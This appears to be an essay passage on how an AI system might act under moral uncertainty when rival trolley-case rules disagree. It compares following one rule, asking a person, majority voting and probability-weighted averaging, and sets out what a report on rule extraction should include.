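If rivals agree on every possible case, an agent can act without choosing between them. The three trolley rules do not. Suppose an AI system has to decide about the trapdoor and about pushing a man to save a thousand before anyone has judged either case, and that it gives each rule a probability of one third. It could use any of four policies:

- follow one chosen rule and ignore the others
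- act only where all the rules agree, and otherwise ask a person
- do what most of the rules say
- average over the rules, weighting what is at stake under each one by its probability

Averaging requires numbers that the rules don't contain. The rules specify which acts are permissible, but not how bad a wrong act is, or even whether a permissible rescue is better than standing by. Let us assume that a permissible rescue is better by the number of people saved minus the number of deaths, with a death used as a means still counting as ten under the weighing rule. Breaking a ban is also assumed to be worse than standing by, by the equivalent of K extra deaths. The table shows how much better it is to act than to stand by.

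| Case | Means rule | Contact rule | Weighing rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor, five saved | −K | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 10 = −5 | −(K + 1)/3 |
| Push, a thousand saved | −K | −K | 1,000 − 10 = 990 | (990 − 2K)/3 |

Averaging forbids pulling the trapdoor lever whenever K is positive. It favours pushing the man to save a thousand if K is below 495 and forbids it if K is above that.

| Policy | Trapdoor | Push to save a thousand |
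|---|---|---|
| Follow the means rule | forbid | forbid |
| Follow the contact rule | permit | forbid |
| Follow the weighing rule | forbid | permit |
| Act only on agreement | ask | ask |
| Majority | forbid | forbid |
| Average, with K = 100 | forbid | permit |
| Average, with K = 1,000 | forbid | forbid |

Following one rule makes a system predictable and its decisions easy to explain. In work on moral uncertainty, the usual version of this policy is *My Favourite Theory*, under which people act on whichever theory they find most probable. When rival rules are equally probable, there is no favourite, so somebody has to pick one on other grounds, such as simplicity. The standard objection to *My Favourite Theory* is that it ignores the stakes. Someone following it who is 51% confident in a theory that permits an act, and 49% confident in one on which the act is terribly wrong, would go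 ahead even for a trivial gain.

When a system acts only if the rules agree and otherwise asks a person, each answer is also new evidence. If the person's answers are reliable and one of the three rules is right, asking about both cases will show which. But the person may not be able to answer before the trolley arrives, and then the five will die. The system must also ask more questions as researchers find more rival rules. If every pattern of verdicts were admissible, it would have to ask about every kind of case that nobody had judged. The policy also doesn't protect against a mistake that all the listed rules share, so a system using these three would manufacture Foot's drug without asking anyone.

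A majority always gives an answer when the number of rules is odd, but the answer depends on how one counts them. Suppose the extractor returns the contact rule in three wordings: never kill by touching, never kill by bodily contact, and never cause a death with one's own body. If each wording gets a vote, the trapdoor lever becomes permissible by three votes to two. The weighing rule could distort the count even more, because its weight is adjustable. Every whole-number weight from 5 to 999 fits the five verdicts and permits pushing a man to save a thousand, so this rule alone could get 995 votes.

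Giving each group of similar rules one vote would help, but someone has to decide which rules are similar. The means and weighing rules both count against using a death as a means, and if they share a vote, the trapdoor case is a tie. If votes are weighted by probability, it is better to divide a rule's probability among its versions, so that together they have no more influence than the original rule had. But under My Favourite Theory, splitting a rule with a probability of 40% into two equally probable versions could make it lose to a rule with a probability of 30%.

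The main objection to averaging is that the verdicts don't determine K. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord compare acting under moral uncertainty to social choice, the problem of combining many people's preferences into one decision. They argue that the right method depends on what information the theories provide. Some theories only rank acts, some also specify how much better one act is than another, and some do so on a scale comparable with those of other theories. Averaging requires such a common scale. The means and contact rules only sort acts into permissible and wrong, so whoever chooses K adds their own moral judgment.

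Large numbers can also dominate the average. With K at 100, pushing a man to save a thousand is better on average if the weighing rule has a probability of just over 9%. If the push would save a million, a probability of about 0.01% is enough. If we instead treat the bans as absolute, with K infinite, even a tiny probability that a ban is correct outweighs any number of lives. If one improbable rule absolutely forbade acting and another absolutely forbade standing by, averaging would give no answer.

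Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, discusses three worries about treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts: moral claims may not have intermediate probabilities, we may be unable to compare values across theories, and people may also be uncertain how to act under moral uncertainty. The last worry applies to the trolley example. If K is 100, the majority policy and the averaging policy disagree about pushing a man to save a thousand, and someone unsure which policy to use would need a further policy to choose between them. Some critics reject the whole project because, they argue, if pushing the man is wrong, being uncertain about it doesn't change what a person ought to do. Even if they are right, developers have to decide what an AI system does when its principles conflict.

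Asking a person seems the best default when there is time, because it is the only one of the four policies that can correct the list of rules. Occasionally asking about cases where the rules agree would also catch some of the mistakes they share. Developers still need a fallback for emergencies. If they choose averaging, they should publish K and show which decisions would change if K were larger or smaller.

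### Reporting an extraction

Suppose somebody extracts the means rule and reports only that it reproduces all five verdicts. A developer reading the report can't tell that the contact rule does equally well and would permit pulling the trapdoor lever. The table uses the earlier example of ten runs on the trolley verdicts to show what a fuller report would contain and which mistake each item helps prevent.

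| Item | Trolley example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Ten, with the settings that varied | Taking the result of one run for the only possible result |
| Extractor and executor | The models, versions and prompts | Attributing the models' values to the person |
| Rivals found | Means rule six times, contact rule three times, weighing rule once | Treating a perfect fit as proof of one rule |
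| Agreement on new cases | 53% of pairs of runs on the trapdoor, 80% on the thousand | Assuming that rules which fit the old cases equally well will agree on new ones |
| Cases that split the rivals | Both new cases, with each rule's verdict | Relying on the chosen rule where the verdicts don't support it over its rivals |
| Criterion of choice | Bodily contact seems morally irrelevant | Presenting an assumption as a finding |

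Some of these items can mislead without further detail. A list of rivals should group principles that give the same verdicts on a broad set of cases, so that three wordings of the contact rule don't count as three rivals. The researcher should also describe how they searched for rivals. The agreement figures need a description of the new cases and how they were chosen, since everyday cases and cases designed to separate the rivals will give very different figures. Reporting how often the executor changes its verdict on a repeated case helps readers allow for that noise.

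The criterion of choice is the easiest item to leave out, because a researcher who finds the contact rule absurd may not notice having made a choice. It is best to write the criterion down before running the extraction, since someone who sees the rivals first can look for a criterion that favours the rule they already like. For example, someone who likes the contact rule could choose brevity as the criterion if that rule is shorter. If the report states the criterion, a reader who thinks bodily contact matters can accept the ten runs and still choose the contact rule.
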